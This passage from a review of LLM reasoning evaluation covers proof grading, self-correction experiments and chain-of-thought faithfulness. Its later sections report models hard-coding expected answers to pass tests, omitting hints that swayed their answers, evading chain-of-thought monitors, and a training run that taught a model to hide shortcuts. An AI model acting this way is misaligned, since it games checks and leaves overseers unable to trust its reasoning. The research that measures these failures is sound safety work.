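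In a Korean case from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a model accepted a summary that correctly described a contract as void but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal. A reader who saw only the summary would have little reason to suspect the omission. However, a reference can also include reasoning that the model lacks the information to reproduce. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares a model's reasoning with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and notes that one of the Court's findings relied on information the model did not have, such as the parties' submissions. RGDT-Bench avoids this problem by putting the required rules and evidence in the prompt.

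In mathematics, models with similar final-answer accuracy differ greatly in how often a correct proof supports the answer. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts grade the proofs behind correct final answers to competition problems. Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8%, but o3's by almost 30%. When two graders marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

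LLM judges can be lenient about missing assumptions in proofs too. In an example from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a proof about graphs needed the assumption that the graph was connected. A human expert gave half marks to proofs that omitted it, while the LLM judges did not penalise the omission properly.

Giving the judge a reference solution has had mixed results. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge without reference material scored weak proofs 1.7 points too high on average, on a 0–7 scale. But when Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges the official solution, the judges' accuracy at marking proofs right or wrong changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, none of the changes statistically significant. An official solution shows one way to prove the result. Unlike the references in RGDT-Bench, it doesn't list what every acceptable answer must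 contain, so the judge still has to work out whether a missing step matters.

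## Experiments on correcting a chain after objections

When a checker flags a fault in a chain, it can send the objection back to the model and request a revision. The revision may remove the fault, but if the objection was false, it may replace a good step with a bad one. Experiments on correction therefore have to count both the wrong answers the model corrects and the right answers it changes to wrong ones.

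### Correction with and without outside information

Suppose a model rejects an insurance claim as late and overlooks the waiver in the file. Asking it to check its answer again gives it no outside information, and researchers call correction under this condition *intrinsic* self-correction. Telling it that its third step is wrong reveals both that there is an error and where it is. Showing it the page with the waiver adds evidence, and running a calculator or solver adds the result of a computation.

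In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often could not improve their reasoning unaided. Tyen and colleagues found that same year that models could fix errors once they were told where the errors were. This suggested that locating a mistake was harder for models than repairing it. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the distinction between aided and unaided correction still matters for reading newer results, because many "self-correction" methods use a search engine or a solver.

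### A simple model of repeated correction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe correction with two rates. Let *k* be the share of right answers that the model keeps in a round of correction, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. If accuracy before the round is *a*, accuracy afterwards is:

- new accuracy = k × a + c × (1 − a) = c + (k − c) × a

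Accuracy stops changing when the new value equals the old one. Solving a = c + (k − c) × a gives the limit:

- limit = c ÷ (1 − k + c)

Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by k − c. If a model keeps 95% of its right answers (k = 0.95) and fixes 20% of its wrong ones (c = 0.20), the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80, and each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance.

| Starting accuracy | After one round | After two rounds | After five rounds | Limit |
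|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.8375 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The same model with the same prompt therefore becomes more accurate on hard questions and less accurate on easy ones. The starting accuracy affects how long the process takes but not the final accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tested this on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight benchmarks. They estimated both rates from a single round, in which they just asked the question again, and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They tested only unaided correction, so the fit may be worse when a tool supplies new evidence each round.

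The model assumes that the two rates stay constant, but they may not. Suppose a language model gets 100 questions wrong, has a 40% chance of fixing each of 50 of them in each round, and can never fix the other 50. On average, it fixes 20 in the first round, so c is 0.20, and 12 of the remaining 80 in the second, so c falls to 0.15. Yang and colleagues found the rates stable enough in their experiments, but a long series of corrections on a mixed set of questions could stop short of the predicted limit.

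With a perfect checker, the model revises only wrong answers, so k is 1 and accuracy approaches 100%, however small c is. With c at 0.20, accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 0.87 in five rounds. An experiment that uses the answer key to decide when to stop creates this situation artificially, so its gains are weak evidence of how much a model would improve if it had to decide for itself.

### Why false objections are costly

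A round of correction raises accuracy only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils. If a model with 60% accuracy fixes 20% of its wrong answers, its accuracy rises only if it spoils less than about 13% of its right ones. At 95% accuracy and the same fix rate, the limit is about 1%, because the model has 19 right answers for every wrong one.

False objections are common in long chains. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag about 64% of flawless 20-step chains if its errors are independent. If the model gives up its right answer in a tenth of those cases, it loses 6.4% of its right answers per round. With c at 0.20, the limit is then 76%. If the checker wrongly flags only 1% of steps, the limit is 92%. Objections from language models can also be irrelevant, since the 11 models that Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested still had difficulty writing good critical questions.

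Making the model accept fewer objections doesn't change the limit if it rejects valid and false ones at the same rate. Suppose a checker objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Suppose also that the model finds the right answer half the time after accepting a valid objection, and always ends up wrong after accepting a false one. If the model accepts every objection, c is 0.40, the spoil rate is 0.20 and the limit is 67%. If it accepts a random half of the objections, both rates halve and the limit is still 67%.

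The limit rises only if the model can distinguish valid objections from false ones. If it accepts 90% of valid objections and 30% of false ones, c is 0.36, the spoil rate is 0.06 and the limit is 86%.

### CorrectBench

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares correction methods on a common benchmark, CorrectBench, which covers general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The benchmark has about 100 questions from each of seven existing datasets. The next table gives some results, averaged over several models. The first row shows accuracy with a plain prompt, and the other rows show the change from that baseline in percentage points.

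| Method | Outside information | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | None | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 | 80.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | None | +18.9 | +5.8 | +4.2 | +2.3 |
| Self-Refine | None | +22.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | +4.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | None | +0.7 | −18.8 | −10.1 | −11.2 |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | +8.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 | +7.2 |
| RARR | Yes | +18.3 | +2.5 | +7.7 | +4.7 |

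In CoVe, the model generates questions to test its draft, and in Self-Refine it criticises and rewrites its answer. Both methods improved accuracy on all four sets without outside help, contrary to the pessimistic early findings. Tie and colleagues ran Reflexion both with and without tools, which gives the clearest evidence of what outside information adds. Without tools, Reflexion did much worse than a plain answer on three of the four sets. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck repeating wrong answers.

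The large gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, should be interpreted cautiously. GPQA questions normally offer four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, yet the plain answers averaged only 18.6%, and those from Qwen2.5-72B scored below 10%. Many plain answers may have failed for reasons other than poor reasoning, such as not clearly choosing an option, and a second pass could fix that without improving the argument.

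Tie and colleagues also measured fix and spoil rates, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to revise right and wrong answers. Overall, CoVe fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. RARR, which searches for evidence and edits the answer to match it, fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. The last two columns of the table below apply the keep-and-fix model to Claude's accuracy with a plain prompt, assuming the same rates hold for its own answers.

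| Benchmark | Fixed, CoVe / RARR | Spoiled, CoVe / RARR | Claude's plain accuracy | Predicted after CoVe | Predicted after RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.6% / 30.7% | 8.1% / 5.5% | 32.3% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| AQUA | 36.0% / 49.3% | 8.0% / 4.3% | 81.3% | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| HotpotQA | 52.1% / 51.3% | 6.7% / 4.5% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 90.3% |

On HotpotQA, CoVe fixes over half of the wrong answers but barely improves accuracy, because it also makes some right answers wrong, and there are many more right answers to begin with. RARR fixes a slightly smaller share but raises accuracy by 2 points because it makes fewer right answers wrong. Tie and colleagues correctly describe both methods as having high correction rates and low misjudgment rates, but a misjudgment rate of 7% is still too high for a model that is already 88% accurate.

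#### Reasoning models

Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, gain only slightly from additional correction. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which improved slightly on some sets and got slightly worse on others. They attribute this to the model's high starting accuracy and the fact that it already corrects itself.

High starting accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 got only 31% on GPQA and still gained little there. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, improved considerably on most sets. It is also debatable whether DeepSeek-V3 is a reasoning model. Tie and colleagues count it as one because its developers trained it partly on another model's long reasoning, but Ishay and Lee use it as their example of a non-reasoning model.

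Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, report that o3-mini corrected some programming errors from earlier runs, both with and without guidance. But a test that starts from failed programs measures only how often the model fixes them. Someone who doesn't know which programs are wrong would have to ask the model to revise the correct ones too, and would need to know how many of those stay correct.

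### Logical Thoughts weighs each step against its negation

The methods in CorrectBench mostly ask for a general review. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models through Logic*, make the model argue both sides of every step. Their method, Logical Thoughts, takes its idea from proof by contradiction, in which one assumes that a statement is false and shows that this leads to an absurdity. It works as follows:

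1. The model writes an ordinary reasoning chain.
2. For the first step, it completes two reviews, one beginning "this step is true because" and the other "this step is false because".
3. It compares the reviews, quotes the premises that bear on the step, and chooses the more plausible review.
4. If the negative review wins, the model rewrites the step with that review as a hint, discards all later steps and continues from the new one.
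5. It repeats this for each following step until the whole chain has passed.

One example question gives today's date as 10 April 1985, mentions an appointment three days later, and asks for the date ten days ago. The model subtracted ten days from the appointment instead of from today. The negative review of step 6 identified the wrong date in step 4, and the model corrected the answer to 31 March. Step 4 had passed its own check, so the method caught the error two steps late.

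Zhao, Li and colleagues tested five models on eight tasks. The main baseline was the same model's chain without the checks. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 40 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in 12 and fell in 4. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 94.3% to 95.7% on GSM8K and from 71.6% to 74.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. The accuracy of the smallest model, Vicuna-7B, hardly changed.

They also compared the method with simpler checks, using GPT-3.5:

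| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | Questions about dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain without checks | 78.8% | 57.1% | 51.3% |
| "Double-check the step" | 76.2% | 56.2% | 51.6% |
| Argue against the step, then look for a contradiction | 77.7% | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Argue for and against, then choose | 80.2% | 60.6% | 52.4% |

Simply asking the model to double-check lowered accuracy on both sets of mathematics questions, and asking it to argue only against the step still lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy rose on all three sets when the model also wrote a defence of the step. This fits the theory that an objection should not count until there has been a chance to answer it. It probably also reflects a habit of the models, since Zhao, Li and colleagues observe that a model told to explain why a step is false will try hard to find something wrong with it.

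On questions about dates, the method led GPT-4 to fix 21% of its wrong answers and spoil 1.8% of its right ones, raising accuracy from 83.1% to 85.2%. On a task of tracking shuffled objects, GPT-3.5 fixed 3.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6.6% of its right ones, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.3%. If those rates stayed constant, repeating the procedure would eventually lower GPT-3.5's accuracy on this task to 37%.

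Zhao, Li and colleagues give an example in which the model accepted a false objection. Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second, and the question asks for his total. The chain correctly calculated that he scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second half, for a total of 9. The negative review objected that the chain should have added 25% of 4, which is 1, to 4. This also gives the second-half score of 5, but the review called it the total. The model preferred this review and changed its answer from 9 to 5. A calculator would have confirmed that both calculations give 5, but it would not have shown that the review had mislabelled the result.

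### Critical-Questions-of-Thought questions a plan before the answer

Logical Thoughts revises a finished chain. Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, instead have the model question its plan before it writes an answer. The procedure has four stages:

1. The model sketches a plan that separates premises from conclusions, without giving an answer.
2. It answers eight yes-or-no critical questions about the plan.
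3. If at least seven answers are positive, it goes on. Otherwise it starts again with a new plan. After five attempts, five positive answers are enough, and after ten attempts the model uses its latest plan regardless.
4. It follows the plan and writes the answer.

The questions come from Toulmin's parts of an argument and include whether the premises are clear, whether evidence supports them, whether the logical connections are valid, and whether the conclusion is plausible. They are the same for every problem, unlike Walton's questions for particular types of argument. None is directly about exceptions, so a plan to reject a late insurance claim could pass without anyone looking for a waiver.

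Counting the answers also departs from formal argumentation, in which one undefeated attack is enough to remove an argument. Under the seven-of-eight rule, a plan can go ahead even if the model has answered that the plan's logical connections are invalid. In practice, though, the rule prevents one mistaken "no" from rejecting a good plan.

Castagna and colleagues tested five models on 20 reasoning questions and 20 mathematics questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. The method scored higher than both a plain prompt and a prompt to think step by step in eight of the ten combinations of model and subject, and on average about 5% higher than these baselines. In mathematics, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 8.75 with a plain prompt and 9.65 with the method.

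They also tested two models with the plan but without the questions:

| Model and subject | Plain prompt | Plan only | Plan and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning | 8.05 | 8.30 | 8.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B, reasoning | 6.75 | 6.85 | 7.30 |
| Nemotron 51B, mathematics | 8.75 | 9.00 | 9.15 |

About half of the total gain comes from planning alone. The questions add between 0.10 and 0.45 points. With 20 test questions per subject, a difference of 0.10 is a total of 2 points across all 20 answers. The grading is also uncertain because GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested. When it marked an answer down for length, the researchers gave it follow-up instructions, which may have helped the methods that produce longer answers.

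Castagna and colleagues observe that their method never led a model to an answer it could not give without the method, but made the right answer more likely when the model could already produce it. Since the method starts over when a plan fails, the critical questions seem to filter repeated attempts rather than guide the repair of a particular fault.

### ARGUS looks for the cheapest repair

Starting again discards the sound parts of a chain along with the faulty ones. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) instead repairs the existing explanation. It represents a model's explanation as a Dung-style graph of arguments and attacks, and uses grounded or preferred semantics to test whether the main argument stands. When new evidence alters that argument's status, ARGUS searches for the smallest change that restores the desired status.

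The idea of minimal repair comes from the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In Giovannelli and Kent's summary, a rational revision accepts the new information, avoids contradictions and keeps as many old beliefs as possible. Xiao and Li prove that their repairs satisfy an adapted version of the AGM conditions, and that every revision satisfying those conditions corresponds to such a repair.

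The insurance case shows why the weights on edits matter. Suppose the explanation rests on lateness (A), and someone then raises the waiver (B), which attacks A. Adding the argument that the signer had no authority (C), together with its attack on B, would restore A in two edits, while deleting the attack from B to A would restore it in one. If every edit counts equally, the smallest repair is therefore to delete that attack, which ignores the waiver's effect on A.

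A user has to put a high penalty on such deletions and allow C only if something in the file supports it. The user also has to choose the desired status carefully. If the waiver is valid, the right revision is to give up A and base the rejection on excluded damage (D), but a search set to keep A accepted will favor revisions that preserve it.

The decision problem for finding repairs can be solved in polynomial time under grounded semantics. Under preferred semantics it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For larger graphs, Xiao and Li offer an approximation that considers only a neighbourhood of the graph, and a version for a logic-program solver.

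ARGUS was tested on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. It scored 10.3% higher on faithfulness and 14.5% higher on contestability than the strongest argumentation baseline, and it needed fewer edits than the other methods that can repair explanations. These are relative gains, so a baseline faithfulness score of 0.60 would become about 0.66. Both scores measure the quality of the explanation rather than the accuracy of the answer.

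Minimal repair can conflict with accuracy. If a model has misread the whole policy, a small edit may leave most of the misreading in place.

### Revision with a logic-program solver

In Ishay and Lee's system, the argument is a program written in answer set programming. After each run, the model receives the solver's output and either accepts the solution or rewrites the program, up to a maximum number of revisions. They tested the system with five models on six benchmarks of logic puzzles, planning and revisable reasoning.

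| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 51.3% |
| Model writes one program, without revision | 54.6% |
| Model revises the program after seeing the solver's output | 78.0% |

The gain of 23 points from revision is far larger than the gains of Logical Thoughts or Critical-Questions-of-Thought. But the errors that revision removed were mostly of one kind. Ishay and Lee classified the faulty final programs that the four reasoning models wrote for three sets of puzzles:

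| Fault in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Takes too long | 17 | 9 |
| Runs but gives a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |
| Has no solution | 116 | 104 |

Almost all of the reduction came from fewer programs failing to compile. The number that compiled but misrepresented the problem barely changed, from 233 to 231. Revision probably still repaired some misrepresentations, because many of the programs that failed to compile likely contained them too, and fixing only the syntax would have raised the number.

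This makes the headline gain less impressive for checking arguments, because a chain in ordinary language has no syntax errors to fix. If a model leaves the waiver out of its program for the insurance case, the program still compiles, runs and returns "reject", and the solver's output doesn't reveal the omission.

The model also decides when to stop revising. Of the solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek-V3. Three of the five models did worse with revision than without it on questions about whether a conclusion holds in at least one consistent set of beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 71.0% to 55.3%. Although a solver's output is exact, a model can misread it and change a correct program.

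### Argument structure or extra computation?

All of these methods require more computation. Logical Thoughts needs two reviews and a choice for every step, and Critical-Questions-of-Thought may produce ten plans before it answers. More attempts can raise accuracy even without objections. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote over three independent attempts is right 65% of the time, the same as one round of correction in the example with k at 0.95 and c at 0.20. That round also takes about three calls, one each for the answer, the objection and the revision.

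A high fix rate does not prove self-correction either, because a model can fix answers by chance. Suppose a model ignores its earlier answer and simply tries again. Half of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Its accuracy is 60% on every attempt, so retrying does not help. Yet it appears to fix 37.5% of its wrong answers, since some of them were slips on easy questions, and it spoils 25% of its right ones. A study that retried only the failures would report the 37.5% as successful self-correction.

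The existing comparisons only partly answer the question. In Logical Thoughts, the double-check baseline also used extra computation and lowered accuracy on mathematics, so checking again is not enough by itself. But the full method generates more text per step than the double-check, and Zhao, Li and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over several chains. Castagna and colleagues removed the questions but did not replace them with an equal number of new plans.

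CorrectBench reports token use and accuracy on 150 MATH problems. Step-by-step prompting used 1,804 tokens per problem and got 69.5% right, and CoVe used 2,019 and got 75.0%. RARR got 76.3% with only 533 tokens, fewer than a plain answer used, so length alone doesn't explain the gains. However, CoVe's 5.5-point lead over step-by-step prompting is only about eight problems, and results vary between samples. Reflexion without tools scored 4 points above the plain answer on this set, but 10 points below it on MATH in the main results.

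The solver experiments have the most informative comparisons. On the largest logic grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every puzzle with the solver and none without it, using about 25,000 tokens per puzzle in both cases. The improvement therefore did not come from the model generating more text, although the solver adds computation of its own.

Ishay and Lee also kept the revision procedure and replaced answer set programming with a solver for ordinary logic, in which new facts never cancel a conclusion. The models received no reference guide for either language.

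| Task | Answer set programming | Ordinary logic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logic grids | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| Rules with exceptions, conclusion must hold in every case | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 82.1% | 60.1% |

Ordinary logic did better on puzzles without exceptions, perhaps because the models' training data contains more code of that kind. On rules with exceptions, it scored about the same as guessing because the models often output "unknown". Both versions could revise their programs, so extra attempts cannot explain the 57-point gap. For reasoning like the insurance case, a language that can express exceptions improves accuracy substantially, at least when a solver does the reasoning.

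No comparable test exists for objections in ordinary language, but researchers could build one from a few controls:

| Control | What it keeps the same | What a remaining advantage would be due to |
|---|---|---|
| A vote over fresh chains with the same number of tokens | The amount of computation | Correcting instead of trying again |
| "Check this step", with as many calls and words | Computation and a second look | Asking for specific objections |
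| Objections written for a different problem | Their form and length | What the objections say |
| The same objections as a plain list, without attacks or replies | Their content | The argument structure |

Each comparison should include right and wrong chains in realistic proportions and report the fix and spoil rates separately. The most important control for formal argumentation is a plain list of the objections. If a model given the waiver and the doubt about its signer as two separate items in a list revises its verdict as well as a model given the full graph, the benefit comes from finding the objections, and the graph adds little to the correction.

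## Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

In the insurance case, a model can give the excluded damage (D) as its reason when a remark that the office rejects most claims from this address actually determined its answer. A checker that draws the argument graph finds D undefeated whether or not the remark had any influence, because the text is identical in both cases.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a chain is valid from whether it represents the model's decision process. Which matters depends on the purpose. D justifies this rejection regardless of what caused it, but it does not help predict how the model will treat the next claim from the same street.

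In a programming example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), four versions of a model received the same faulty program, and all four passed the visible tests by hard-coding a table of the expected answers. Three of them built the table in their written reasoning. The fourth wrote only general remarks about unusual inputs, which a reader could accept without learning how its program passed the tests.

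### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers most often ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how often its written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

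Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer before, and an answer key obtained without permission. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation.

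The rates depend heavily on the counting method. Young used a second method that searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
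| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepts any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the chain relied on it. A chain that includes "the professor suggests B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B can pass the first test and fail the second. The wording of the hint also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result, and Young thinks more explicit hints are part of the reason. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, since a model that assigns similar probabilities to two options can change its answer after any change to the prompt. Those chains would count as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

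*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes chains that failed the hint test, replaces each with three dots, and counts a chain as faithful if the answer then changes. This is a fair argument against claiming that such chains have no effect on the answer. But passing the test shows only that the chain affects the answer. The remark about the address could also have influenced it, and a policyholder would want to know if it had.

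### Editing the steps

In a second family of tests, researchers change the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, added mistakes to them, or replaced them with filler dots. The answers depended on the chains much more in some tasks than in others, and this dependence was not strongly related to how much the chains improved accuracy.

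Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, refined the method by putting an error into one step of a chain that had led to a correct answer, deleting everything after that step, and making the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU's academic questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 87%, 75% and 58%, so the written steps mattered more where the model was less accurate. The type of error explains little of this difference, because changing numbers had an effect in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic.

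If the answer survives the error, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the error and fixed it, which would mean it was using its written reasoning. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the surviving answers into these two groups. The share it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave it. The share of wrong answers is much more reliable, since two human annotators agreed on whether the answer was wrong in all 500 cases they checked.

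These edits test only whether the text affects the answer. Jia and Mu acknowledge that the edits cannot detect what influenced the text itself.

A reader also cannot easily tell from the text which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how important each step was to the answer, then tries to infer that importance from the wording. This worked reasonably well for incorrect responses but hardly at all for correct ones. An argument graph has the same limitation because it shows which steps the conclusion logically needs, which may not be the steps that led the model to it.

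### Comparing the text with the model's internal activity

With access to a model's internals, researchers can test whether its answer was fixed before the text revealed one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using three methods at many points along each chain of reasoning. They trained a probe, a small program that predicted the final answer from the model's internal activity. They also interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and they had another language model read the chain so far and judge whether the text had indicated an answer.

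On MMLU, whose questions are easier, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate. Stopping the models once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore not needed to get the answer, though it may still have been a sound argument for it.

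The same study also found that sentences expressing backtracking or a sudden realisation appeared almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence also shifted a lot. Expressions of doubt therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, at least at the level of the whole response.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that a probe applied before the model had written anything predicted the use of a hint as accurately as a language model that read the entire chain. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates the activity in each layer into words at every point of the chain, then trains a classifier on those words to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Both methods require access to the model's internal activity, which usually only the developer has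 unless the model is open.

### When a model cannot do without written steps

The results for hard questions suggest that a chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model needs it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued this in 2025 in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If following a hint takes a calculation the model cannot do without writing it out, the calculation has to appear in the text. They tested this with Gemini models, giving some hints openly and others as a rule from which the model had to compute the hinted answer.

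Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. They measured how often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. With simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required computation, it fell to about zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always mentioned them.

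This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one developer's models. However, the experiment cannot show whether a model may be ignoring a complicated hint because it cannot decode it or because writing out the calculation makes it less likely to use the result. Models also differ in which hints they find complicated. Most needed written steps to decode a hint based on multiplying large numbers, while Claude Opus 4.8 could nearly decode it without them. As models improve, fewer hints will require written steps. Still, Dhoot and colleagues found that the rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it stayed at or below 30%, even where a model could have decoded the hint without writing anything down.

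Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that needing the chain is not always enough. Their method compares how often a model gives an answer with and without a piece of information in the prompt:

- share of answers that depend on it, at least = (rate with it − rate without it) ÷ rate with it

Suppose a model rejects 50% of claims when the file contains the remark about the address and 40% when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of every 50 rejections, or 20%, depend on the remark. If only 1% of the chains behind those rejections give it as a reason, the chains omit it in most of the rejections that depend on it.

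Bürger and colleagues applied this to thyroid diagnoses by Qwen3-8B, in cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of finding the diagnosis without a chain. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a note about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. When the researchers added the information only after the model had written its reasoning, the effects were about 7% and 14% of their full size. The information therefore influenced the answers mostly by changing the written steps, even though those steps almost never used it as a reason.

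Their explanation for the conflicting results is that there are several levels of necessity. The insurance case can illustrate them:

| Level | What the model needs the chain for | The remark about the address | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The model could reject the claim without writing anything | Many chains omit the influence |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to work through the policy in writing, but the remark can tip the verdict at the end | Some chains omit it |
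| 2 | The influence too | The remark colours how the model reads the surveyors' reports along the way | Some chains omit it |
| 3 | Several consecutive steps devoted to the influence | The remark is in code, and the model has to decipher it first | Chains mostly reveal it |

The planted calculations are probably at level 3. Prejudices and most remarks that would worry an insurer need no deciphering, so they more likely belong to the lower levels. The experiment covered only models with up to 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

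Other evidence is more favourable. Bürger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read the chains reliably caught frontier models cheating on programming tasks. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a chain and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The second rating resembles warrant completeness, and neither shows what caused the decision.

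### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can change what a model's written reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task, such as using the table of expected answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

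The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

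If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

This is a reason for caution about rewarding well-formed arguments, as Kim and Yang did with the TRACE score. A reward for form also changes what a model writes, and it may be easier for the model to write a tidier chain than to reason differently. The TRACE formula gives no credit to a sentence that only expresses doubt or points out an error, although Boppana and colleagues found that such moments were among the more informative parts of a chain.

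But Google's run does not prove that rewarding a model for stating grounds and warrants would make its reasoning less faithful. The penalty in that run targeted shortcuts, so the model gained directly by not mentioning them. A reward for stating grounds and warrants does not target shortcuts, and could conceivably lead a model to state more of what it relied on. Kim and Yang measured accuracy, not faithfulness, so their experiment does not show whether such a reward makes reasoning more or less faithful.

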